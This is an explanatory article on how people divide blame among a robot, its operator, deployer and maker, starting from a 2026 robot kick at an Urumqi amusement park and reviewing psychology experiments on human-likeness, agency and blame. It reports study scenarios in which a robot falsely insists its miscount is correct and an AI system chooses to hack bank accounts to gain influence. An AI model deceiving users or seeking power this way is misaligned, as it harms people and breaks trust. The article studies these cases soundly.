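# Does a robot's human-like body change who gets blamed when it causes harm?

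## Blame, human-likeness and the people behind a robot

When a robot injures someone, people may blame the robot, the *operator* who controls or supervises it, the *deployer* that puts it to use (such as a restaurant with a delivery robot) or the company that made it. Psychologists, robotics researchers and lawyers study how people divide the blame, and some of them also study whether the robot's looks make a difference. Many robots are arms on a factory bench or boxes on wheels, but a humanoid robot has a *human-like body*, a physical form with features such as a head, face, torso, arms or legs. People may judge it differently for that reason alone.

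Most of the research uses invented cases, but real ones are now appearing. In China, the price of one leading manufacturer's humanoid had dropped to 99,000 yuan by 2025, and science museums, shopping centres and amusement parks routinely display humanoid robots.

### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot was performing martial arts at the Urumqi Botanical Garden's amusement park in Xinjiang, China, when its spinning kick hit a boy in the audience in the abdomen. He crouched down in pain. 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek)'s *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) also reports that the venue had put up no hard barrier and that many children were watching from close by. The boy was not seriously injured, and his parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). Johnson's *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026), citing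 Chinese state media, reports that the park paused the show afterwards.

It is still unsettled which robot kicked the boy and whether a person was controlling it, and both matter a good deal for blame. Many outlets called it a G1, a model by the Chinese firm Unitree that is about 132 cm tall and weighs about 35 kg, according to Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot*. That is roughly the height of a nine-year-old. *Incident 1536*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists the robot only as "likely" a G1 and the exact cause of the kick as unknown. The boy's parents said that staff were steering the robot and that it was not acting by itself, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, part of the Russian state broadcaster. This remains the parents' claim, but it may well be right, since an amusement-park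 manager told China Newsweek that these robots are ordinarily run with a handheld remote control.

Blame could therefore fall on the robot, whoever was operating it, the park that deployed it, or Unitree if the robot was a G1. Some people who watched the video online also blamed the boy or his parents. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* quotes a viewer who blamed the boy for standing there when others had moved, and another who wrote, "That robot knew exactly what it was doing." One of the comments Johnson collected blames the parents for leaving a child so near the machine.

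### Causing, blaming, punishing, paying

Comments like these mix up several judgments. Whether something *caused* a harm is a question of fact, such as whether a foot hit a stomach, and a falling branch can cause an injury too. *Blame* is a moral judgment that an agent is at fault for the harm. *Punishment* means doing something to the agent in response, and plenty of people blame a careless friend without wanting to punish them. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise answer for it, and only a legal person (a human being, or a body such as a company) can bear it.

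Blame and liability can differ greatly. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a study of American mock jurors, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI system cannot be a defendant or compensate a victim, however much fault a juror sees in it. The two can also differ when only humans and companies are involved. If a victim loses $100,000 and a jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 1% on a rich defendant and 98% on a poor one, the American rule of joint and several liability allows the victim to collect the remaining $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. Ordinary people also distinguish between blame and liability. In work by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, cited in the mock-juror study, respondents assigned responsibility for machine-caused harm to both developers and users, but expected the developers to pay more.

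### The path model of blame

How does somebody get from seeing a kick to blaming a particular party for it? The account that most of this research borrows is the *path model of blame*, which the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe set out in 2014. It treats blame as the end of a series of questions, where each answer decides what comes next:

1. Has something happened that breaks a norm? If nothing has, there is nothing to blame anyone for.
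2. Did this agent cause it? Failing to act can count. If the agent had no part in it, the agent gets no blame.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? A surgeon cuts people on purpose and has a good reason. An intentional harm with a bad reason draws the heaviest blame.
5. If not, did the agent have an obligation to prevent the harm, and also the capacity to prevent it? Blame for an unintended harm needs both.

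The model describes the thinking of the person assigning blame, so a false belief affects their judgment in the same way as a true one. A viewer who wrongly thinks the robot saw the boy will blame it because of that belief.

Some evidence suggests that legal-style judgments follow these steps. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants written scenarios about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping built on a cloned voice. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so, and then assigned fault. The factors reliably predicted how the fault of the victim, the user and the deployer compared. But the researchers had written each factor into the scenarios on its own line, so the result shows how people use such information once they have it, not whether they look for it in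 the model's order. The scenarios also involved only software, not robots.

Some psychologists think that blame often comes before judgments about causation and control. On Mark Alicke's culpable control model, people first react to an event or a person they dislike, then adjust their view of causation and control to fit that reaction. If so, it would be hard to explain blame for robots by asking what people believe about robots, because those beliefs might be a result of the blame.

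The path model as it stands, though, gives quite different results for each party to the Urumqi kick. The norm is easy enough to identify (shows should not injure children in the audience).

The robot physically caused the harm with its foot, but viewers disagree about whether it meant to. Those who agree that the robot "knew exactly what it was doing" will find no good reason for kicking a child, and the model then predicts heavy blame. Those who think the kick was a stored routine will turn to the robot's obligations and capacity. It is hard to say what obligations a fairground robot has. On capacity, Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, wrote that robots like the G1 can perform complex programmed movements but still cannot notice and avoid sudden changes around them. If so, the robot could not have held back, and there is no basis left for blaming it.

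Whether the operator is to blame depends on how much control they had over the robot, which is disputed. An operator who triggered the kick, or could have stopped it, is among its causes. Nobody has suggested that the operator meant to hurt the boy. Watching the crowd was presumably part of the job, so the remaining question is capacity, meaning whether the operator could see the boy and how quickly the robot responds to a stop command. Neither is publicly known. More is known about an earlier case. In November 2025 a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four of her teeth. The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and handled the robot wrongly. But a museum official also said that the operator, whom a technology company had posted there full-time, was still in training, so whoever let a trainee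 run a show in front of children may share the blame.

The park looks most at fault. It invited the children, so it had about as clear an obligation to protect them as anyone could have, and a barrier is cheap. The manager who spoke to 中国新闻周刊 under a pseudonym said that his own park bans large, fast movements while robots interact with children, staffs every performance with an operator and a safety officer, and clears the crowd before any big move. The Urumqi park could have taken similar precautions. He also said that the industry has no common standard and that operators don't know what would count as compliance. That might help the Urumqi park with a regulator, but it is less clear that it would change whether the boy's mother blames the park.

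If the robot was a G1, Unitree built a machine that can kick but, by Lim's description, doesn't reliably detect a child in its way. Whether Unitree could have done better depends on what sensing was feasible at that price and on who wrote the routine. Science museums often order Unitree's robots for further development into show pieces, so the manufacturer, a contractor or the venue may have programmed the kick.

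The remaining candidates for blame are the boy and his parents. Lim describes the boy as being of kindergarten age, so he had little obligation or capacity to prevent the harm, but his parents had both. Their defence is that nothing at the venue marked a safe distance.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

The robot is the only party whose blame can range from heavy to none depending on what sort of thing a viewer guesses it is. This is because intention and reasons, and to some extent capacity, are facts about minds. Everyone assumes that an operator or a park manager has a mind and argues about what was in it, but a viewer has to attribute a mind to the robot before judging its intentions or reasons.

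Psychologists call this *mind perception*, and usually measure it along two dimensions that come from survey work by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. *Agency* is the perceived ability to plan, choose and control oneself. *Experience* is the perceived ability to feel, for example pain or pleasure. People tend to credit a baby with a great deal of experience but very little agency. Agency matters in the path model because an agent must be able to choose before it can mean to do harm or hold itself back. The model's questions don't cover experience, but experience does matter for punishment, since it is not clear what it would mean to punish something that cannot feel, and it may affect sympathy.

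A robot's body could affect blame through *anthropomorphism*, which means seeing human traits in something that is not human. In the simplest version, viewers credit a robot that looks like a person with more agency, which makes it easier for them to believe that it meant the kick or could have held back, so they blame it more. Any of these links could fail, and a study that finds a human-like robot "seems smarter" has tested only one of them.

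Names, voices and behaviour, as well as bodies, can lead people to anthropomorphise robots. According to Johnson's description of the Urumqi video, the robot took a few steps back after the kick, stood tall and still for some seconds, and then backed away from the boy again. These movements may have come from balance control or an operator hastily pulling on a control stick, but it is very easy to see dismay in them.

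### What "human-like" covers

Researchers long treated human-likeness as one scale running from low to high. Elizabeth Phillips, working with Malle and others, took it apart in 2018 by studying a large collection of robot photographs. A talk abstract by Malle, Robohub's *What People See in a Robot* (2018), gives three dimensions:

- body and manipulators, such as a torso, arms and legs;
- facial features, such as a head and eyes;
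- surface look, such as skin, eyelashes and signs of gender.

In a study of 24 robots chosen from across this space, the dimensions separately predicted what people inferred about a robot's emotional, social-moral and physical capacities. So two robots that are equally human-like overall can give people quite different ideas of what they can do. The G1 has human-like limbs but very little face. In Urumqi it also wore a blue clown wig, which may count as a surface feature. An experiment on robots with realistic faces may therefore tell us little about how people would judge the G1.

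The study was about inferred capacities and does not directly show whom people blame. Experiments on blame also differ in how they present the robot's body. Some show participants a drawing, a video or a live robot, while others change only a name or label in a *vignette*, a short written story that participants judge. Results from one format may not carry over to the others.

### Two ways to count blame

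Two common ways of measuring blame can give different results for the same case. In a *fixed-total allocation*, participants divide 100% of the blame among the parties. With *separate ratings*, they rate each party's blame on its own scale.

Suppose a study asks participants to divide 100% of the blame for a kick like the one in Urumqi, and one participant gives the operator 40%, the park 40% and the manufacturer 20%. If the researcher adds the robot to the list and the participant gives it 30%, the total for the people and companies must fall from 100% to 70%, whatever she thinks of them. On separate scales, she could give the robot 30 out of 100 and leave the other ratings unchanged. A fixed-total study therefore cannot show, by itself, that blaming the robot reduces the blame people place on others, because the arithmetic forces that result. It also doesn't measure how much blame participants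 assign overall, since the shares add up to 100% for both a freak accident and outrageous carelessness.

Separate ratings have the opposite problem. A participant can rate every party near the top of the scale, which gives little indication of how to divide the damages, as courts often must. Nguyen and colleagues combined separate judgments with a split, which suits their legal subject. Participants first answered true or false to whether each party had any fault, then divided the fault by percentage. They could answer "true" for the AI system without answering "false" for anyone else, but in the percentage question, assigning more fault to one party left less for the others. Participants were judging "legally relevant fault", after some training in what that means, which is close to moral blame but not quite the same.

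### Four views of what the body does

Much of the argument draws on two ideas from outside the laboratory. A *responsibility gap* arises when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. *Moral crumple zone* is Madeleine Elish's term for a nearby person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. If a human-like body draws blame towards the robot, it might make a responsibility gap look more acceptable than it is, or spare the operator some unfair blame.

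Experimental psychologists disagree about whether a human-like body draws blame to a robot. Some think it makes people see a mind in the robot and so blame the robot itself. Others think the body matters little, if at all, and that people respond to how autonomous the robot is and what it does. A third view is that people hold human-like robots to different norms, and so blame them differently for the same act. Still others think human-likeness reduces blame, because people more readily make allowances for a machine that seems a little like them.

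## The view that a human-like body makes the robot a target of blame

The idea that people blame a human-like robot because they see a mind in it fits the path model well. Somebody who watches a robot kick a child can't inspect its software, so they have to guess whether it could detect the child, whether it chose to kick and whether it could have stopped. The robot's body is the most obvious clue. A head with eyes suggests that it can see, and arms and legs like ours suggest that it controls them roughly as we do. A box on wheels offers far fewer such clues, so a viewer may sooner look for a person to blame.

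Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* describes an argument by the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and his colleagues that people may hold a machine morally responsible if it has, or merely seems to have, certain capacities, such as autonomy, the ability to act without human input. The philosopher Markus Kneer likewise suggests that people may blame robots because they are willing to see them as having a guilty state of mind, such as knowingly running a risk. Similarly, when Gray, Gray and Wegner's survey on mind perception asked which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, people tended to pick the one with more perceived agency.

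This view needs evidence that a human-like body adds something to blame beyond what speech and movement already do. *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) cites five cues that lead people to treat a machine as a social partner: it uses natural language, interacts, fills a human social role, sounds human and looks human. The body supplies only the last. People can also see minds where there is no human-like body. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the viewers described the shapes as characters with traits and a story.

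### Robovie and the twenty dollars

The best-known evidence that people will blame a humanoid robot is in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012). Forty undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled robot with a head, eyes and two arms.

The researchers scripted Robovie to be good company, and *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) contains the whole script. Robovie greeted each student by name and offered a handshake, though a fault kept its arm down for about a third of them. It showed the student a bonsai tree and disagreed with a researcher about where the tree came from, and the researcher conceded that Robovie was right. Then it complimented the student's shoes, said it would wear the same ones if it had feet, and apologised for the joke.

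Each student then played a game, with a $20 prize for finding at least seven items from a list within two minutes. Robovie kept count. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to find that many, but Robovie told every student that they had found five and so had not won. When students objected, it replied that it never made mistakes like that and that it was responsible for the judgment. Most of the students argued with it and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to a co-author quoted in a University of Washington news release.

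A researcher then interviewed each student for 50 minutes. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how responsible and how accountable Robovie was. On the same scales, they rated a person who did what Robovie had done and a vending machine that failed to give change. Twenty-six of the 40 students (65%) attributed some level of moral accountability to Robovie. On average, the students held it less accountable than the person and more accountable than the vending machine. Because the sample was small, the true share who would hold Robovie accountable could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths.

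One student, who put Robovie at six or seven, said that it "holds in his hands my twenty dollars". Another, when the interviewer asked whether Robovie could be an enemy, answered, "He wronged me today." Others excused the robot. One compared forgiving Robovie to forgiving a dog that has tracked mud through the house, because it is just a dog, and another wondered whether they had spoken loudly enough for the robot to hear. Many students also thought that Robovie could think, feel happy or be a friend. A good number of them seem to have judged Robovie as somebody, if not quite as a person.

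But Kahn and colleagues did not test a non-humanoid robot, so they could not show that Robovie's body affected how much people blamed it. The vending machine is a poor comparison because it differs from Robovie in nearly every way. Robovie talked, moved about, made jokes and said it was responsible. It had also just cost the student real money, whereas the harm involving the vending machine was imaginary. A talking box on wheels with the same script might have drawn just as much blame.

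The students may also have blamed Robovie because they had just lost $20. People who lose a game they play with a computer tend to blame the computer, but take the credit when they win. Van der Woerdt and Haselager, in *When robots appear to have a mind* (2019), attribute this to self-serving bias, which doesn't depend on a human-like body, and not to seeing a mind in the machine. The interview may have made the students more likely to blame the robot. In the manual, some eighty questions come before the rating scales, many of them about whether Robovie, the vending machine and a human have feelings, consciousness or free will.

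Robovie seemed to act by itself, but a researcher hidden in another room controlled its speech and movement, a method robotics researchers call the "Wizard of Oz" technique. The interviewer told the students this only after they had given their ratings. The students who held Robovie accountable for the miscount were therefore blaming it for a verdict that the research team had written in advance. This doesn't weaken the study as a test of the path model, which concerns what people believe. But the students probably thought the robot was making its own decisions, and their ratings might have been much lower if they had known about the operator.

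Kahn and colleagues speculated well beyond the finding about a withheld $20. Time quotes their suggestion that most people may come to see a robot that kills in war as "partly, in some way, morally accountable".

### Two coverings for one robot

Eight years before the Robovie study, Hinds and colleagues ran the kind of comparison it lacks. They paid 292 students to collect parts in a mock depot with a partner called Chip, who knew where everything was and carried the bins. Chip was a man for some students and a robot for the rest. The same man steered the robot and spoke for it from the next room.

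The researchers used one robot and changed its covering. The human-like version had a face, ears, hair, a torso, arms and legs, and it wore a denim shirt, khaki trousers and a baseball cap. The machine-like version was angular and metallic, with its main part in a silver box. Both had the same voice and followed the same script. This isolates the effect of the body about as well as a live experiment can, although "body" here includes clothes and hair.

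The task took about 20 minutes and the researchers planted mishaps in it. Chip sent the student to a wrong drawer, for example, and there were too few parts of the right colour. Every pair then received the same mixed scores, from 72% to 100% on the four bins, however well they had done. Students rated how responsible they themselves felt for the task, how much credit their partner deserved and how much blame. The averages, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

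| | Human partner | Human-like robot | Machine-like robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own responsibility | 4.81 | 4.64 | 5.02 |
| Credit to the partner | 4.54 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Blame on the partner | 3.27 | 3.39 | 3.30 |

Students felt less responsible with the human-like robot than with the machine-like one (p = .01) and gave the human-like robot more credit (p = .004), but they did not blame it significantly more (p = .63).

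Later papers sometimes misreport this. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) write that Hinds's team found people blaming a human-like robot for failure more than a machine-like one. The original paper has no such finding. Students did keep less responsibility for themselves when Chip looked human, and the mistake could come from assuming that they blamed the robot instead. But the responsibility questions asked how far students felt that doing well was their job and how much ownership they felt of the task, and a person can feel less of both and still think their partner did nothing wrong.

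Even the responsibility result doesn't follow human-likeness neatly. People felt slightly more responsible with the actual man than with the human-like robot, but they should have felt least responsible with him if they handed over more responsibility the more human their partner seemed.

The blame questions were sensitive enough to detect an effect of the robot's rank. The instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor, and students blamed robots with the supervisor label much more (3.83, against 3.07 for peers and 3.13 for subordinates). Changing that one word moved blame by about 0.7 points, while giving the robot a face, limbs and clothes moved it by 0.09. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the data are compatible with a true effect of the body from about −0.3 to +0.5 points, which would allow a modest increase in blame but not one as large as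 the label's.

Defenders of the view can fairly reply that the human-like Chip wasn't very human-like. In a pilot with 94 people on a Stanford plaza, the human-like version scored 3.69 out of 7 for human-likeness and the machine-like one 2.90, so both fell on the machine side of the midpoint. The machine-like version also spoke with a man's natural voice, which may have made it seem more human than it looked. Hinds and colleagues expected more advanced humanoids, such as Honda's ASIMO, to have stronger effects, at least on how much people rely on a robot. Defenders can also cite Bertram Malle and colleagues' 2016 experiment with drawings, in which a humanoid robot received about as much blame as a human and a mechanical robot received much less, though that experiment mainly concerns the norms people apply to robots.

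### Dropping the giraffe or throwing it

If a human-like body affects blame by making people see a mind in the robot, then robots that seem to have more of a mind should get more blame. Van der Woerdt and Haselager tested this using psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of how people judge one another's failures. We tend to pity a student who fails a test after trying hard, because ability is largely out of their control, but we are less kind to one who went out partying, because they could have controlled their effort.

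The researchers showed 63 people online videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at seven tasks. In one task, NAO had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half the participants saw the giraffe slip from its hands, which looks like a lack of ability. The others saw NAO grasp the giraffe properly and throw it away, which looks like a lack of effort.

People who saw the apparent lack of effort attributed more agency to NAO (2.80 against 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 5) and blamed it more (2.04 against 1.55). Agency and blame had a correlation of 0.82. When the researchers statistically held agency constant, the difference in blame disappeared, as one would expect if the throwing raised blame by making NAO seem in control of its actions. Minjoo Joo's 2024 experiments, in which people who saw more mind in an AI blamed it more, also support the link between perceived agency and blame.

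There is therefore some evidence that people blame the robot because they attribute a mind to it, but this evidence has two weaknesses. First, participants rated agency and blame in the same questionnaire, so they may have been annoyed with NAO first and then decided that it had acted on purpose, as Alicke's model of blame would suggest. Second, the difference in blame disappeared when the researchers controlled for how predictable the robot seemed, so people may have been reacting to their surprise at seeing a robot hurl a giraffe across the room.

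Both groups in the experiment watched the same humanoid, so NAO's behavior, not its looks, explains why one group saw more agency and assigned more blame. The blame was also low in absolute terms. Even the group that saw NAO throw things away gave it about 2 out of 5, and participants chose "not at all" in 35% of all their answers about the robot. They were more disappointed in the robot that seemed not to try, but they were no angrier with it and no keener to put it away. Weiner's theory would predict both more anger and less willingness to help toward a person who seemed not to try.

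### When a clever robot gets less of the blame

In the giraffe videos, NAO clearly caused the failure. Kawai and colleagues studied a case where it was unclear whether the robot was the cause, and there perceived agency had the opposite effect.

In one experiment, 48 Japanese adults in their twenties played a money game against three partners in turn: a woman, a small robot called Sota and a tablet computer. In each of ten rounds, the player and the partner separately chose to ask for more or give way. If only one asked, that one got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both asked, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither got anything. The researchers falsely told players that people earned 500 yen on average. All three partners chose at random, asking for more in six rounds out of ten, and every player fell short of 500. Players then rated how much they and their partner had each caused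 the shortfall, and how responsible each was for it.

Either side could be at fault for a disappointing total in this game, and players mostly blamed themselves. Against Sota, they rated their own responsibility at 4.33 out of 7 and the robot's at 3.02. They rated the computer's responsibility at 3.10 and the woman's at 3.42, but the differences between partners were not significant.

Players also rated their partners' minds. The more agency they saw in Sota after the game, the less cause (a correlation of −0.40) and responsibility (−0.43) they assigned to it relative to themselves. Kawai and colleagues suggest that players thought a capable robot was unlikely to have been the one that played badly.

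This need not contradict the giraffe study. In the path model, a viewer asks whether an agent caused the harm before asking about its intentions or capacities. If the robot clearly caused the harm, seeing more agency in it makes the act look more deliberate or more avoidable, and blame goes up. If it is unclear who caused the harm, seeing more agency in the robot can make it seem less likely to have done so. Nobody disputes that the robot's foot hit the boy in Urumqi, so his case looks closer to the giraffe study, at least for blame of the robot. In a factory accident where a worker and a humanoid were lifting something together, a robot that seemed clever might be blamed less than one that seemed stupid.

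Players who saw Sota as more able to feel did tend to assign it more responsibility (a correlation of 0.34), which the path model would not predict. Kawai and colleagues suggest that players may have thought a robot with feelings was acting selfishly because of them, or that a machine that seemed to feel may have made players uneasy, so they judged it more harshly. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The sums were also tiny, and Kawai and colleagues expect that people might assign more responsibility to a robot after a serious loss or a death.

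Kawai and colleagues found no significant link between perceived mind and responsibility for the computer, and suggest that looking human may trigger this kind of judgment. This is the closest their study comes to supporting a role for the body, but the support is weak. The correlation between experience and responsibility was 0.34 for the robot and 0.284 for the computer. With 48 people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.285 to be significant, so the computer's fell just short and the two results hardly differ. The gap for agency was wider (−0.43 for the robot and −0.23 for the computer), but the researchers did not report a test of whether the robot's correlations differed from the computer's.

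Players heard both machines described as an artificial intelligence that read their facial expressions through a camera. The robot, Sota, also had a head and arms, nodded, greeted them and said it would do its best. On average, players rated its agency somewhat higher than the computer's after the game, but they gave both machines the same score, 3.42 out of 7, for having caused the loss.

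## The view that autonomy and conduct matter more than the body

Sota and the tablet tied in Kawai and colleagues' money game, which is roughly what one would expect if people blame a machine based on its apparent autonomy and what it did, and its looks matter little. The path model is compatible with this view, since none of its questions is about appearance. Someone who knows that a robot chose its own movements can conclude that it could have moved differently, even if it has no face.

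Self-driving cars illustrate this view because they look much like other cars. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) cites two studies in which people blamed an autonomous vehicle for an accident more than they blamed an ordinary car, but less than they blamed the ordinary car's driver.

### One accident, two labels

Rael Dawtry and Mitchell Callan's own experiments are the best evidence for the view. Many earlier studies used dilemmas in which a robot openly chooses whom to harm. Real robot injuries mostly happen in factories during the robot's routine work, and to an onlooker they can look much like an accident with an industrial loom. So Dawtry and Callan wrote 24 short accident stories that gave no information about any choice the machine had made, and varied only what they called it. In one, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant when a sharp metal rod goes through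 their shoulder. Some participants read that an "autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod along the line, and others read that a "fabrication machine" was.

Each of the 145 participants in the first study read eight stories, four about robots and four about machines. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the robot's or machine's agency (for instance, whether it could exert self-control), how much it was to blame, and how much a manager directly responsible for safety was to blame. They rated the robots 0.27 points higher than the machines on agency and 0.29 points higher on blame. The manager's blame differed by only 0.03 points between the two kinds of story (p = .57).

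A second study, with 143 participants, dropped the manager and added questions about experience, such as whether the machine could have emotions. This time the robot label raised agency ratings by 0.30 points and blame ratings by 0.35. It did not change experience ratings, which were near the bottom of the scale for both robots and machines. Evidently, people can blame a robot without thinking it can suffer. But because almost nobody thought these machines had feelings, the study can't show how people would judge one that seemed to.

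Dawtry and Callan then estimated how much of the extra blame came through agency. In the first study, the label added 0.27 points of agency, and each additional point of agency was associated with 0.57 more points of blame. The product, about 0.15 points, is roughly half of the label's total effect on blame. The share was similar in the second study, where the remaining effect was statistically significant. So people seem to blame an "autonomous robot" more partly because they see more agency in it, and partly for some reason that the agency questions didn't measure.

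These two studies have some weaknesses. One of the three blame questions was really about causation. The label also changed two things at once, and "robot" may bring to mind images, perhaps of a human-like body, that "machine" does not. The effect was also small, at about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. It is more firmly established than any effect of the body in Hinds and colleagues' experiment, but it isn't clearly larger than the body effect their data can't rule out.

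### A cleverer robot in the same body

Dawtry and Callan's third study avoids some of these problems. They asked 282 people to read about ABTAC, an armed, two-legged humanoid robot for military use. One version had "state of the art" senses that gave it a detailed picture of its surroundings. The other had cameras, microphones and motion sensors. The versions also differed in how well the robot could recognise people, find its way and track targets, and in how much human oversight it had.

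After rating the robot's agency, everyone read the same account of a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. A commanding officer orders a technical operator to send the robot in, it fires its machine gun in circumstances that are "not fully clear", and a civilian girl later dies of her wounds. Participants rated the blame of all three on separate scales from 1 to 7:

| | Less capable robot | More capable robot |
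|---|---|---|
| Blame on the robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Blame on the operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Blame on the officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |

Only the difference for the robot was significant (p = .005). Participants rated its agency before they knew about the shooting, so blame can't have influenced those ratings, as it may have in the giraffe study. The blame score here also left out the question about causation. The study is good evidence that perceived abilities raise blame, but it can't show whether a human-like body does, because the robot was humanoid in both versions.

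Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, looked for the point at which a machine becomes capable enough to blame. Their robot, Jarvis, runs a farming company's potato fields. It uses a new fertiliser although it is aware of a 20% risk of polluting the local groundwater. The 347 participants each read about one of three versions of Jarvis:

- The simplest had concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but none of pollution or human health.
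- The middle version had those missing concepts, could hold a conversation, and formed and tested guesses about what people were thinking, an ability that psychologists call *theory of mind*.
- The most advanced also had something like emotions. It learned "distress", for example, by associating the word with a low battery or an overheating motor.

Participants blamed the simplest Jarvis much less than the others and rated it much less reckless, where recklessness means knowingly running a serious risk. The middle and advanced versions got about the same blame, so adding emotions did not increase it. This fits Dawtry and Callan's finding that experience did not explain the extra blame. Kneer and Stuart conclude that the threshold is theory of mind. They may be right, but the middle version gained several abilities at once, and a robot with no concept of pollution can hardly know that it is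 risking any. The concepts of pollution and risk would quite possibly have been enough on their own.

People judged using the fertiliser about equally wrong whichever version of Jarvis did it, but how much blame they thought the robot deserved for a wrong act depended on its abilities.

### Who was making the decisions

Two years after the experiment with Chip, Pamela Hinds returned to the subject of blame. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) examined a robot's autonomy and its transparency (how well people can tell why it acts as it does) rather than its body and rank.

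NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* describes a later experiment on autonomy by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan. They gave 164 people stories about a human and a robot failing at a task together, and asked them to divide the blame among the human, the robot and the environment. A non-autonomous robot got almost as little blame as the environment, while an autonomous one got almost as much as the human. The university's press release says participants "usually" blamed the autonomous robot, but according to the researchers' abstract, the human still got slightly more blame.

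In these stories, the human operated the ordinary robot but only monitored the autonomous one. Participants may therefore have been responding to the human's smaller role as much as to the robot's abilities. Robot autonomy and a smaller human role usually go together in real workplaces, so the stories give a fair picture of how people would react to an accident, but they make the effect of the robot's own abilities harder to measure.

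A machine without a body can also get more blame when it chooses its own actions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote a story in which a person uses an AI system and the system hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In the second, the user only tells it to make money, and it chooses hacking itself. In the third, it decides on its own that money would increase its influence and chooses how to get it. Between 52 and 56 people judged each version, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The AI's blame was 47.4 when it followed orders, 73.7 when it chose the means and 73.2 when it chose the goal as well.

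In both this story and Jarvis's, blame rose sharply when the machine had picked the harmful act, and giving it grander ambitions added nothing. As robots become more capable, blame on them may therefore rise sharply when they first seem to choose what they do and very little after that, rather than rising steadily.

On this view, the most important unsettled fact about the Urumqi kick is who was controlling the robot. Viewers who believe the parents' account should put little blame on the robot, however human its arms and legs look. Those who think it was acting on its own should blame it much more.

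### What it knew and which rule it broke

On this view, blame also depends on conduct, meaning whether the machine broke a norm and whether it knew what it was doing. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used an earlier version of the fertiliser story to compare a robot with other kinds of agent. Jarvis was a human employee for some of the 513 participants, a company (Jarvis Ltd.) for others, and a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions" for the rest. The story also varied whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser pollutes groundwater, and whether many local people fell ill after a dry season or nobody was hurt because heavy rain diluted the fertiliser.

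Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. Once the effects of the other factors are set aside, it accounted for about 22% of the remaining variation in people's ratings, compared with about 4% for the type of agent. People were as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the human or the company did. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might mean this loosely, so they offered weaker wordings, including "knew" in scare quotes and "had information that", but participants did not prefer these for the robot. Participants also blamed the company, which has no body, about as much as the human.

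The exception is a difficulty for the view because it concerns the cases that matter most, those in which people are harmed. When the pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot significantly less than the human or the company. They even blamed a robot that knew of the danger less when people fell ill than when rain prevented the harm, though this difference was barely significant (p = .047). Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that once somebody is hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, a robot that injures a child would get less blame than its perceived knowledge alone would suggest.

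*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously and contributed to the same harm. The settings included automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants put more blame on the agent that had broken a norm than on the one that had followed it, and the size of this difference did not depend on whether the human or the machine had broken the norm.

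Other studies do find that the type of agent matters. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, people in the US, Japan and Germany judged an action about equally wrong whether a human or a robot pilot did it, but held the human more responsible, by 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. On average, they still rated the robot's responsibility above the middle of the scale. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles in a version of their hacking story, and people saw the human as more of a cause than the AI even when each did exactly what the other had done.

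Separating judgments of the act from judgments of the agent resolves part of this conflict. In Stuart and Kneer's study and the pilot study, people applied much the same standard to the act but differed over how much blame or responsibility the robot could bear. The path model predicts this because it deals with the norm before the agent's mind, but it doesn't explain why Meier and colleagues found no difference in blame. People may be more even-handed when a human and a machine appear in the same story, but nobody has shown that.

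These reductions have nothing to do with appearance, however, because the stories vary the kind of agent without describing its body.

### Minds that come from the wording

Almost all of this research relies on written descriptions, and their wording can lead people to attribute a mind to the robot and then blame it. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments about a robot or a human whose action had good or bad consequences. When the stories used mentalistic descriptions, which attribute states of mind to the agent, people held the robot more responsible for a bad consequence than for a good one, although they did not see the bad one as more intentional. For the human, people rated both responsibility and intention higher when the consequence was bad.

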